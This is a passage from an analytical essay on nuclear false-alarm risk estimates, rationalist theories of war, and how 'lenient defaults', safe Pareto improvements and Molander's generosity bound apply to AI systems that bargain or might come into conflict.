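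To get a yearly rate, the model multiplies the frequency of each kind of false alarm by the probability of every step that must follow, then adds up the routes. Barrett and colleagues were unsure of most inputs, so they gave each one a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The main ones were:

- **Alarms:** between 1977 and 1983, the United States held 43 to 255 low-level conferences a year, and either none or two at the middle level.
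- **Crises:** a crisis on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis most likely occurs once in 50 years, and at most three times. It lasts 13 to 30 days.
- **Checking:** officers need 1 to 6 minutes on average to resolve a low-level alarm.

In the base case, the median probability of a mistaken launch was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%. The mean was higher because a minority of runs gave very high risks. The middle 90% of results ranged from 0.02% to 7% a year. If the yearly risk stayed constant for 50 years, the lower figure would imply a 1% chance of at least one mistaken launch, and the upper figure a 97% chance.

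A second version of the model rules out launches on warnings that come during calm periods. The median then falls to 0.003 and the mean to 0.01, with a 90% range of 0.00001 to 0.05. Crises therefore account for about half of the average risk in the base case, although they are assumed to take up only about 14 hours a year. An hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. A lenient default that switched off in a crisis would give no protection in the hours when a mistaken launch is most likely, though an alarm is also most likely to be real in those hours.

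### The value of more time and lower alert

Barrett and colleagues also modelled two ways to reduce the risk. In the first, one or both countries keep their missile submarines far from the other's coast, so that the missiles take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the second, which Podvig had proposed, one or both keep their forces on lowered alert half the time. The table gives the median yearly probability of a mistaken launch.

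| Measure | Neither side | One side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines moved back | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Submarines moved back, no launches in calm periods | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Lowered alert half of the time | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Lowered alert half of the time, no launches in calm periods | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Moving the submarines helps because most false alarms can be resolved if officers have a few minutes to check them. The model assumes that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved falls exponentially with the time available. If checking takes 3.5 minutes on average and leaders have w minutes, the chance is e^(−w/3.5). In the model's central estimate for a crisis, Russian leaders have 16 minutes to decide about apparent land-based missiles, which leaves about 1% of alarms unresolved. They have almost no time to decide about apparent missiles from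 a nearby submarine, so nearly every such alarm is unresolved when they must decide.

The key quantity in that formula is the ratio of the time available to the time needed for checking. An AI system with five seconds to decide could be better placed than a missile officer if its checks took half a second. Designers could raise the ratio by speeding up the checks or by agreeing to keep the fastest weapons out of reach of the other side's systems.

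Lowered alert is more like a lenient default, because it changes the response to an alarm but not the evidence. The benefit follows almost by definition from Barrett and colleagues' assumption that a country at lowered alert never fires back at a false alarm. If both countries spend half their time at lowered alert, the risk therefore falls by about half.

They also assume that neither side can tell when the other has lowered its alert. Podvig argued that an attacker who could never tell would have to treat the other side as fully alert all the time. Mutual inspection threatens this assumption, since a rival that could read a system's code could also read its schedule for being lenient. A program could instead decide at random, at the last moment, whether to be lenient, so that its code would reveal only the odds. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular tests of whether outsiders can detect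 the lowered alert, because the first country able to do so might be tempted to strike.

Both measures reduce the modelled risk even if only one side adopts them. For lenient defaults, this means one owner could lower the risk of accidental conflict without waiting for an agreement. The model does not include what that owner might lose by going first.

### Other estimates

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, had earlier modelled a nuclear war that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes his calculation, which multiplies four numbers. In his model, events that could start such a crisis happen 0.06 times a year, and a third of them lead to one. The chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon is between 10% and 50%, and so is the chance that this use leads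 to full-scale war. The resulting probability of full-scale war from such a crisis is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The first two numbers come from history, but there are no past cases from which to estimate the last two.

Hellman later came to prefer a simpler method, which he uses in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020). To estimate the risk of full-scale nuclear war from any cause, he tries to rule out values that are too high or too low. A risk of 10% a year is almost certainly too high, because the chance of surviving 60 years would have been less than one in 500. A risk of 0.1% a year seems too low to him, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war. That leaves roughly 1% a year, or a range of 0.3% to 3%.

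Only the upper limit has much evidence behind it. The chance of 60 years without a full-scale war would be about 94% at a risk of 0.1% a year and 55% at 1% a year. The peaceful record therefore fits the 0.1% figure, which Hellman rejects, somewhat better than the 1% figure he accepts. His estimate also matches the median of Barrett and colleagues, but theirs covers only mistaken launches by two countries. If both were right, false alarms would account for nearly all of the danger of nuclear war, which few specialists believe.

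Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that near misses, as well as the years without war, are evidence about the risk of war. He compares each year to the toss of a coin that has always landed on tails, meaning no war, but has sometimes teetered on its edge first. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, when a burst tyre led to a fatal crash. But Concorde's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank, so anyone who had studied them could have seen the danger before the crash.

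A weakness of the analogy is that engineers can inspect a punctured tank, but people can only judge how close a war came to happening. President Kennedy put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100.

Baum and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, and sorted the ways a nuclear war could start into 14 scenarios. They declined to give a probability because at that stage it would have taken "considerable guesswork". Their reluctance carries more weight because two of the three had helped build the 2013 model. They contrast Lewis and colleagues, who argue that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, with Tertrais, who argues that none has since 1945.

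The most useful later figures come from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability of an inadvertent nuclear detonation by 2030, meaning one by a country that wrongly believes it is under attack. The median was 1.3% among specialists and 0.1% among superforecasters. Over about six years, that is roughly 0.2% and 0.02% a year, well below the 2013 model's median of 0.9%. The survey covered all countries, unlike the 2013 model, so the gap would be wider if both covered the same countries.

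I would not treat the survey as a correction of the model, since nobody has a track record of predicting events this rare. The middle half of the specialists' answers ran from 0.1% to 10%, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved much sooner. But the survey suggests that people who weigh the whole situation put the probability of a mistaken launch below the model's estimate.

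The respondents also estimated how much several policies would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, defined as one causing at least 10 million deaths. The specialists' median estimate was a 20% reduction if each country reviewed its own systems to find and fix routes to accidental or mistaken use, and a 25% reduction from a secure communications network between leaders. The superforecasters expected reductions of 10% and 15%. Almost nobody thought that either measure would increase the risk, but 8% of specialists and 11% of superforecasters thought that ending the American president's sole authority to order a launch would do so, because it would slow the response in a crisis and make deterrence less credible.

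### The guesses behind the numbers

The most important probabilities in the 2013 model concern events that have never happened. No American false alarm is known to have reached a top-level conference. Barrett and colleagues therefore used a standard statistical rule, which implies that after n occasions without an event, the chance of it happening on the next occasion averages 1/(n + 2). If there were 60 mid-level alarms in the 37 years that the model covers, each new one would have a one in 62 chance of reaching the top, giving about one top-level alarm in 37 years. With 600 alarms, the result would be almost the same. The number of alarms nearly cancels out, so this part of the estimate depends mostly on how long the world has gone without a top-level alarm. Barrett and colleagues noticed a milder version of this effect when they tried lower alarm rates, which reduced the modelled risk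 less than proportionally.

The chance that a leader would then order a launch is even less certain. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues rely on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Russia did not fire. The same rule gives an average launch probability of one in three. For a crisis they have no case, so they assume that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which averages one in two. Podvig doubts that the 1995 alarm reached the point of a decision by Yeltsin. Without that case, the calm-period figure would also be one in two, but there would be no evidence that any false alarm had ever reached a leader.

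History provides only a weak check on the result. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch would reject a yearly probability above about 8%, and almost all of their range is below that. They also built the model with alarm data that were about 30 years old, because NORAD stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s.

Developers could fill part of this gap by putting an AI system through thousands of realistic false alarms and counting how often it strikes, which nobody can do with a president. But even if the system behaved the same way in a real standoff, the tests would not measure how often real attacks occur, and the illustration shows how much depends on that rate.

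Another problem is that Barrett and colleagues model the benefits of restraint but not its dangers. They count only wars that start by mistake and assume that neither side's posture affects the chance of a crisis, so a country that never fired under any circumstances would add nothing to the modelled risk. The model omits B, the harm from holding back under real attack. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that new postures could create new dangers. For example, if Russia came to expect American submarines to stay far away, the United States could use that expectation to launch a surprise attack from close range.

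The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the first report of the study to which Hellman had sent comments, concludes that the policy relevance of an overall risk figure is unclear and that comparing options is more useful. For lenient defaults, a comparison is misleading if it counts the accidents leniency prevents but not the attacks it might invite. Baum and colleagues describe the same trade-off for alert levels: high alert probably discourages deliberate attacks but makes accidental launches more likely, so the best level depends on the relative size of the two risks.

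Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, argues that Russian leaders who doubted that their forces could survive an American first strike would be more likely to launch on a false alarm that looked serious. In the illustration, that doubt raises B and lowers the threshold for striking. Barrett suggests that the United States could reduce that doubt by using less accurate submarine warheads or by verifiably taking some land-based missiles off alert. But these steps could conflict with the American requirement to be able to destroy Russian forces.

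The survey allows a rough estimate of the trade-off. The superforecasters put the chance of a deliberate nuclear detonation by 2030 at 0.5% and of an inadvertent one at 0.1%. The specialists put them at 1.0% and 1.3%. Suppose that a more lenient posture halved the inadvertent risk, and that both kinds of detonation would do equal harm. On the superforecasters' figures, a rise of one tenth in the deliberate risk would cancel the gain. On the specialists' figures, the deliberate risk would have to rise by about two thirds. Estimating how much leniency would actually change the chance of attack requires models of deterrence.

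## Theories of why rational parties fight, and what leniency would change

The statistical models cover only wars that start by mistake. Many wars have other causes, and a lenient default may do nothing about those or even make them worse. Theorists usually begin by asking why rational parties fight at all, since war destroys value and some settlement should therefore suit both sides better.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) describes two sides dividing $100. Either can start a war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if side A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides shares c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This assumes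 that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize finely.

An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides could not agree on one of the deals that would have left both better off, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

### Fearon's explanations

One obstacle is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not. If both were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them. They could share what they know, but each has reasons to exaggerate its resolve or hide its plans. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia had reason to bluff, and largely ignored the warning. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost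 sure they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they would not have believed an announcement alone, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

A war of this kind can follow from a sensible gamble. In the $100 example, suppose A does not know whether war would cost B $10 or $45, and thinks the two equally likely. B would accept as little as $40 in the first case and $5 in the second. If A demands $60, it gets $60 for certain. If it demands $95, it has an even chance of getting $95 or a war worth $30 to it. That averages $62.50, so A does better with the larger demand despite the risk of war. Fearon shows that talk alone would not reduce the risk in a model like this, because B would always say whatever made A demand least. Costly signals such as mobilising troops are more believable, but they can also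 make war more likely.

The sides may also be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can make a believable promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever trusts wrongly may be killed. In the $100 example, if whoever attacks first wins 80% of the time, a surprise attack is worth $60, and no split can give both sides that much. Peace becomes impossible once the attacker's chance of winning passes 70%. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been that large. He thinks they more often make other causes of war worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept.

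A rising power has a similar problem, because it cannot make a binding promise not to demand more once it is stronger. A declining rival may therefore attack early. Fear of Russia's growing strength, for example, made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

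Rational parties may also fight because the stakes are hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, since the sides can usually pay compensation or draw lots, as mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem. A lottery could settle who gets the throne, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something held it to the agreement.

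*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, accepts his conditions as necessary for war but not as sufficient. Whether a particular dispute ends in war is then partly chance, so Fearon's theory can identify what makes war possible but cannot predict or fully explain which crises end in war.

### Why advanced AI systems might still fight

Clifton extends this theory to advanced AI in work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, mainly by adding miscoordination. Fearon assumed that rational states will find a peaceful equilibrium if one is available. Clifton assumes only that each party does what seems best given its beliefs, which may be wrong. In the game of Chicken, two drivers who each think the other will probably swerve can both go straight and crash.

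Incompatible commitments are the most dangerous form of miscoordination. Suppose two systems each commit to fight unless they get $70 of the $100, because each expects the other to settle for $30. They will go to war even if both commitments are credible. Better commitment technology does not solve this, because a system must sometimes commit before it knows what the other has committed to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that readable code may make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible, although it also lets systems verify cooperative ones.

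Clifton also considers preferences that make conflict more likely. A spiteful system values harm to its counterpart, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its counterpart forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. Extreme cases seem unlikely, but milder versions would still leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can gain by giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's by more.

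Very capable systems might avoid many conflicts by proving what they know and binding themselves to agreements, but Clifton gives several reasons why they might not. Early in development, building a more transparent system could take so long that its owner would fall dangerously behind. Systems may also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect an opponent or design a successor that will keep a treaty. Even mature systems would face the computational limits on disclosure described earlier.

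Of these reasons for fighting, lenient defaults can help most with the order in which abilities arrive. A rule for holding back is much simpler than a verifiable treaty, and one owner can adopt it alone. However, the system must be able to detect when its predictions are unreliable.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A lenient default is mainly meant to prevent fights in which two sides that both want peace attack out of fear. Neither Fearon nor Clifton gives this kind of fight much weight. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve a Stag Hunt if they could talk, and Clifton thinks rational agents are unlikely to settle on the worse equilibrium. But talking helps little if each side must decide within minutes whether an alarm is real.

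In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980), an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so. Schelling asks whether a small fear of attack can grow in this way until it causes one.

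Schelling first tests the idea on two players who calculate perfectly. Peace is worth 1 to each, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. These payoffs make the game a Stag Hunt. Each player also has some chance of attacking for no good reason, and both know what it is. The table shows a player's expected payoffs when the chance is the same for both.

| Chance of an unprovoked attack | Both plan to hold back | Strike a rival that plans to hold back |
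|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

If the chance of attacking is below 50% for both players, both hold back, and the danger stays at its original level. This threshold comes from applying the earlier Stag Hunt formula to these payoffs. If the chance passes 50% for even one player, the other has reason to strike first, and both attack. Fear does not build up gradually, because each player knows that a 20% risk does not justify a strike and that the other player knows this too.

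Fear can build up, however, when the players depend on imperfect warning systems. A player that sees its rival as more dangerous will fire on weaker evidence, accepting a greater risk of attacking by mistake. The rival then has good reason to fire on weaker evidence too. That makes the first player less safe, so it requires even less evidence before firing.

Whether this process stops depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side raises its chance of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point for every point the other's rises. If a faulty sensor adds 4 points to the first side's chance, the second side adds 2, the first adds 1 more, and so on. The total increase levels off at about 5.3 points for the first side and 2.7 for the second. If each side instead added 1.2 points for every point, each increase would be larger than the last, and a small fault could end in war.

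Fearon notes that Powell denied that any such spiral exists between rational adversaries. Schelling's calculation for players without warning systems partly supports Powell. The disagreement has limited bearing on lenient defaults, because Schelling does find a spiral when warnings can be wrong, and the proposal is about AI systems that make such errors.

Both sides in Schelling's model would be better off if both required more evidence before attacking. If they were equally likely to attack without provocation and had to use identical warning systems, they would do best with no warning system at all. But Schelling saw that an agreement to require more evidence would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count radars, but they cannot see how long a government will wait to be sure. Mutual inspection could help AI systems enforce such an agreement, because a system's rule for waiting might be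 visible in its code. If two systems verified that each other's defaults were lenient, they would have something close to the agreement that Schelling thought governments could not check.

His model also limits how lenient the two sides can safely be. They can do without warning systems only if a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. If such an attack were worth 2 and peace 1, each side would need to detect more than half of all attacks to keep its rival from gaining by striking. The warning systems would then have to stay on, so some risk of false alarms would remain.

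### What a lenient default would change

A lenient default does most to ease the fear of pre-emption, and it can help even if only one side adopts it. In the example where each side added 1.2 points for every point, suppose one side became more lenient and added only 0.5. The reactions would then shrink each round, and the 4-point fault would raise the first side's chance of a mistaken attack by 10 points in total instead of setting off an endless spiral. Schelling similarly argues that a householder has less reason to shoot first if he knows the burglar's gun may not be loaded, so a known chance that one side will fail to fire can make both safer.

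That holds only if the householder has no wish to shoot. A side that requires more evidence before acting will miss more real attacks, which makes a surprise attack more attractive to a rival looking for an opportunity. Schelling's preferred remedy was a secure second-strike capability for both sides.

How leniency affects miscoordination depends on the game. In a Stag Hunt, two systems avoid conflict if both cooperate whenever they cannot predict each other. If only one is lenient, the other may still attack out of fear, though it has less to fear once it can verify the leniency. In Chicken, a lenient driver swerves, so one is enough to prevent a crash. But a system known to yield invites larger demands, and its counterpart may commit to them in advance.

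The same problem arises with incompatible commitments. A system committed to fighting for $70 could add a clause to drop the demand if it could not verify its counterpart's commitments in time, which would prevent some disastrous fights. But if the counterpart could read the clause, it would have an incentive to make its own commitments hard to verify. An owner could limit the damage by making the system lenient about uncertain attacks but firm about demands. A rival that saw only restraint might take it for weakness, but mutual inspection would help it see that the system was still firm about demands.

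Leniency does little to prevent wars that arise from bargaining with private information, because neither side has mistaken a false alarm for an attack. When A demands $95 and B refuses, A knows that war may follow and B knows what A wants. Leniency could even make this kind of war more likely if A took it as a sign that fighting would cost B a great deal. If A came to think there was a 75% chance that B's cost was $45, the $95 demand would be worth $78.75 to A on average, well above the safe $60. A would then be even more inclined to demand $95, and B would fight if A was wrong about its cost.

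A lenient default does little to solve commitment problems, and it can make one of them worse. If attacking first wins 80% of the time, a rival has reason to strike even when it knows that no attack is coming. A system that waits longer before responding may raise the attacker's chances further. Leniency also doesn't help when a declining power attacks a rising one, because the declining power may have predicted the future correctly. The rising power would need to make a binding commitment to limit its later demands. Disputes over indivisible stakes likewise require compensation or a lottery whose result both sides must accept.

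A lenient default doesn't prevent conflict with a counterpart that wants it, and may let that counterpart strike first. Clifton suggests changing the training environments that reward spite and looking for signs of it inside the system. A lenient system could stop giving its counterpart the benefit of the doubt if it found convincing evidence of spite, but it would still give it to a spiteful system that hid its motives well.

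### Remedies for the other causes

Conditional disclosure is meant to prevent conflict caused by private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also discover a weak point that the rival could then attack, so the country refuses and a war can follow. With conditional disclosure, the country would reveal its strength only to a rival whose program was already bound not to exploit what it learned. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could get while the others punished it, including those that cannot be improved for one side without hurting another.

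The requirements are severe. Each side must be able to prove that what it discloses is true, make commitments that the other can check, and condition its choices on a shared random signal. The proof uses programs that disclose only to exact counterparts, which makes it as brittle as the identity check described earlier, though the paper also constructs a more flexible version. The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists but doesn't guarantee that the sides will choose it. Clifton also warns that partial progress could backfire, because getting better at making commitments may encourage more threats before it makes agreements reliable.

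Safe Pareto improvements are meant to address miscoordination. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and a safe one does so however the parties would have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers owners who have representatives, such as AI systems, play a game for them. Even if the owners don't know what the representatives will do, they can jointly instruct the representatives to consider only some strategies and to value the outcomes differently. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which two players replace a game of Chicken with a less harmful one.

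| Outcome | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First goes straight, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players first commit to real actions and payments that produce the new payoffs, then choose symbolic moves. If both choose "straight", a lottery determines whether they really crash, with probability 5/12, or both swerve. The other outcomes use a concession that the second player would never make by default. This concession gives the first player 8 points, some of which the first player has promised to pass on.

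Unlike a lenient default, this arrangement does not reward a more aggressive opponent. In both games, going straight is worthwhile only if the other player is at least five-sixths likely to swerve. The players therefore have no reason to change how they play, and every outcome is at least as good for each of them as before. A crash is still possible, but it does less damage on average. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code. If the programs' ordinary choices would clash, a "renegotiation" step replaces the result with one that is better for both.

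The players must be able to make binding commitments before the game, and must expect to play the replacement game as they would have played the original. They must also agree on which improvement to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games. Payments made improvements available much more often, but also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because payments could shift gains from one player to the other.

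Conditional disclosure and safe Pareto improvements both rely on commitments that each side can verify, so they are least useful when a system cannot tell what its counterpart will do. Two systems could fall back on a lenient default when verification fails.

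## How much leniency programs can afford when predictions contain errors

A system that defaults to leniency when it cannot verify its counterpart should be lenient enough to keep one misprediction from starting a long feud, but not so lenient that the counterpart does better by defecting. The upper limit is easiest to calculate for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and almost the same calculation applies to programs that meet only once.

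### Tit-for-tat with errors

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, in which players' moves contained no errors.

Suppose that two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round the victim retaliates, while the first player copies the victim's last move and cooperates. In the round after that they swap roles. They go on taking turns to exploit each other, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second error can restore cooperation or tip them into constant mutual defection. If mistakes in both directions are equally likely, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes in the long run, and each averages

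(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

Two players who tossed coins would do just as well, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out.

Making errors rarer does not raise this average. Feuds start less often but last longer, because only another error can end them. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, shows that if the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, a single error leads to continuous mutual defection, which is worth only 1 point a round.

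The balance between the two directions of error does affect the average score. Suppose a player wrongly defects with probability a after the other has cooperated, and cooperates with probability q after the other has defected. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) uses a formula which implies that two such players each cooperate in q/(a + q) of all rounds. If a is three times as large as q, they cooperate a quarter of the time and average about 1.7 points. If a is 1% and q is one third, they cooperate 97% of the time and average 2.97. Players can therefore repair most of the damage by deliberately raising q, their generosity, which is the probability of cooperating when strict reciprocity would call for defection.

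### Molander's bound

Molander showed that a player can be generous without risking exploitation, up to a limit. Let g be the player's generosity. A counterpart might defect once and then go back to cooperating. The defection gains it T − R. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs the counterpart R − S. The trick does not pay as long as

g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

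A counterpart might instead defect in every round, earning T with probability g and P the rest of the time. That is no better than steady cooperation as long as

g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

Molander's bound is the smaller of these two numbers. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they are one third and one half, so a player can forgive a third of all defections without giving a rational counterpart a reason to defect.

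This assumes that the game goes on indefinitely. If each round has only a probability w of being followed by another, retaliation may never come, and the first limit becomes 1 − (T − R)/[w(R − S)]. When w is 7/8, the player can forgive at most 24% of defections. When w is 2/3, the limit is zero, and below that a single defection is profitable even if retaliation is certain in any next round.

Dealing with several partners can also lower the limit on generosity. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* studies players whose experience with one partner affects how they treat another. More crosstalk and more partners both reduce the maximum generosity that can withstand a player who always defects. An AI system that applied what it had learned from one rival to the next would face the same problem.

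### Simulated populations, tournaments and people

Nowak and Sigmund tested generosity in a simulated population in 1992. As Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe it, the experiment started with 99 random rules. Each rule set one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and another after the other player defected. Nowak and Sigmund added a near-copy of tit-for-tat that followed the original 99% of the time. Rules that scored well grew more common. At first the rule closest to constant defection seemed likely to take over, but then the near-copy of tit-for-tat began to spread. Much later, the rule closest to repaying all cooperation and forgiving a third of defections replaced all the others.

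Núñez Rodríguez and Neves prove a simplified version of this result with three rules: constant defection, near-tit-for-tat and a generous rule. From some starting populations, the generous rule displaces both others if its generosity stays below Molander's bound. Slightly above the bound, the defectors can still die out, but the generous players coexist with the near-tit-for-tat players.

Generosity succeeded in the original simulation only after stricter players had reduced the number of defectors. The first AI systems with lenient defaults could not be sure that defectors were already rare among the counterparts they met.

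In later simulations, other rules did better. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reports the unexpected success of a rule that cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. After a mistaken defection, two players using this rule defect together once and then return to cooperation. Against a constant defector, however, the rule cooperates every other round, so the defector averages 3 points per round, as much as it would earn from mutual cooperation.

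Leniency can also increase until cooperation fails. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations in which players always had a small chance of making the wrong move. Populations of 1,000 players with a 1% mutation rate reached the highest possible payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma tried, but many populations of 100 remained at low payoffs. Cooperation typically broke down because reciprocators drifted toward too much leniency. When nearly everyone cooperates, a rule that would forgive anything does about as well as a careful one, so it can spread unchecked until defectors appear. In large populations, a variety of rules slowed this drift. A few powerful AI systems would be closer to the small population, although their owners would choose the rules deliberately.

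Tournaments between submitted programs produced results similar to those of the early simulations. *When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports a noisy tournament held at Stanford, in which tit-for-tat did rather poorly, while programs did quite well if they cooperated more than their partners. The Derived Belief Strategy, the best independent entry in the noisy part of a 2005 tournament, was more selective. It tried to infer its opponent's rule so that it could tell an accident from a change of policy.

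People also become more lenient when they know that errors happen. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had 384 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas at Harvard. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight, and players saw their partners' actual moves but not their intended ones. The benefit of cooperation to the partner ranged from 1.5 to 4 times its cost.

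When the benefit was at least twice the cost, players cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. Right after a partner's first defection, they cooperated in 63% to 77% of cases, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many players retaliated only after two defections in a row, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, which was too low to sustain cooperation, players cooperated 32% of the time and constant defection earned the most.

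Cooperation also depended on how often errors occurred. When the benefit of cooperating was highest, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors and 82% with one error in sixteen moves, but only 59% with one error in eight.

Some players said they had tried to exploit the leniency of others, for example by cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping that their partners would blame the computer. A program that could read its partner's rule would know which defections would be forgiven. If the partner retaliated only after two defections in a row, the program could defect in every other round and never trigger retaliation. It would average 4 points per round, and its lenient partner 1.5. Random generosity is safer under mutual inspection, because a partner that reads the code can learn how often the program will forgive but not when.

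### A program that simulates its counterpart

Programs that meet only once have no earlier moves to copy, but they can copy a simulated move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that Oesterheld first proposed in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move.

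The small chance ε of cooperating outright prevents the endless regress described earlier. When two copies meet, one of the nested copies eventually cooperates without simulating anything, and each copy above it then cooperates in turn. This takes 1/ε runs on average, or three if ε is one third.

The same ε also measures how generous the program is, so it cannot be too large. Let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates. The program then cooperates with probability

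c = ε + (1 − ε)p.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the opponent earns 3pc + 5(1 − p)c + (1 − p)(1 − c) on average. Replacing c by its value gives

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

An opponent that always cooperates (p = 1) earns 3. This is the most it can earn if its payoff is still rising when p reaches 1. The slope there is 1 − 3ε, so full cooperation is the best reply only if ε is at most one third.

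This is the same bound as Molander's. Both methods give two thirds at Oesterheld's slightly different payoffs, where T = 4. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain the connection by treating the nested simulations as rounds of an imaginary repeated game. A program that cooperates outright is in the first round, and any other program responds to the round before its own. An opponent that defects slightly more often gains T − R each time but also meets more defection in return, as it would in a real repeated game.

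If ε is slightly above the limit, the lenient program loses more than its opponent gains. When ε is 0.4, for example, the opponent's best reply is to cooperate about 83% of the time. That raises the opponent's average from 3 to only 3.02, while the lenient program's average falls to 2.68.

### When the simulation is wrong

So far the program has simulated its opponent perfectly. Suppose instead that the simulation shows the wrong action with probability m, whichever action is the true one. Some defections now look like cooperation and go unanswered, so exploitation becomes more attractive. Repeating the calculation with this error gives a lower limit:

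ε ≤ 1 − 2/(3 − 5m).

The table shows the greatest leniency allowed at several error rates, and how two copies would do against each other if both used it.

| Chance of misprediction | Largest safe ε | How often each copy cooperates | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 100% | 3.00 |
| 1% | 32% | 98% | 2.98 |
| 5% | 27% | 89% | 2.88 |
| 12% | 17% | 73% | 2.65 |

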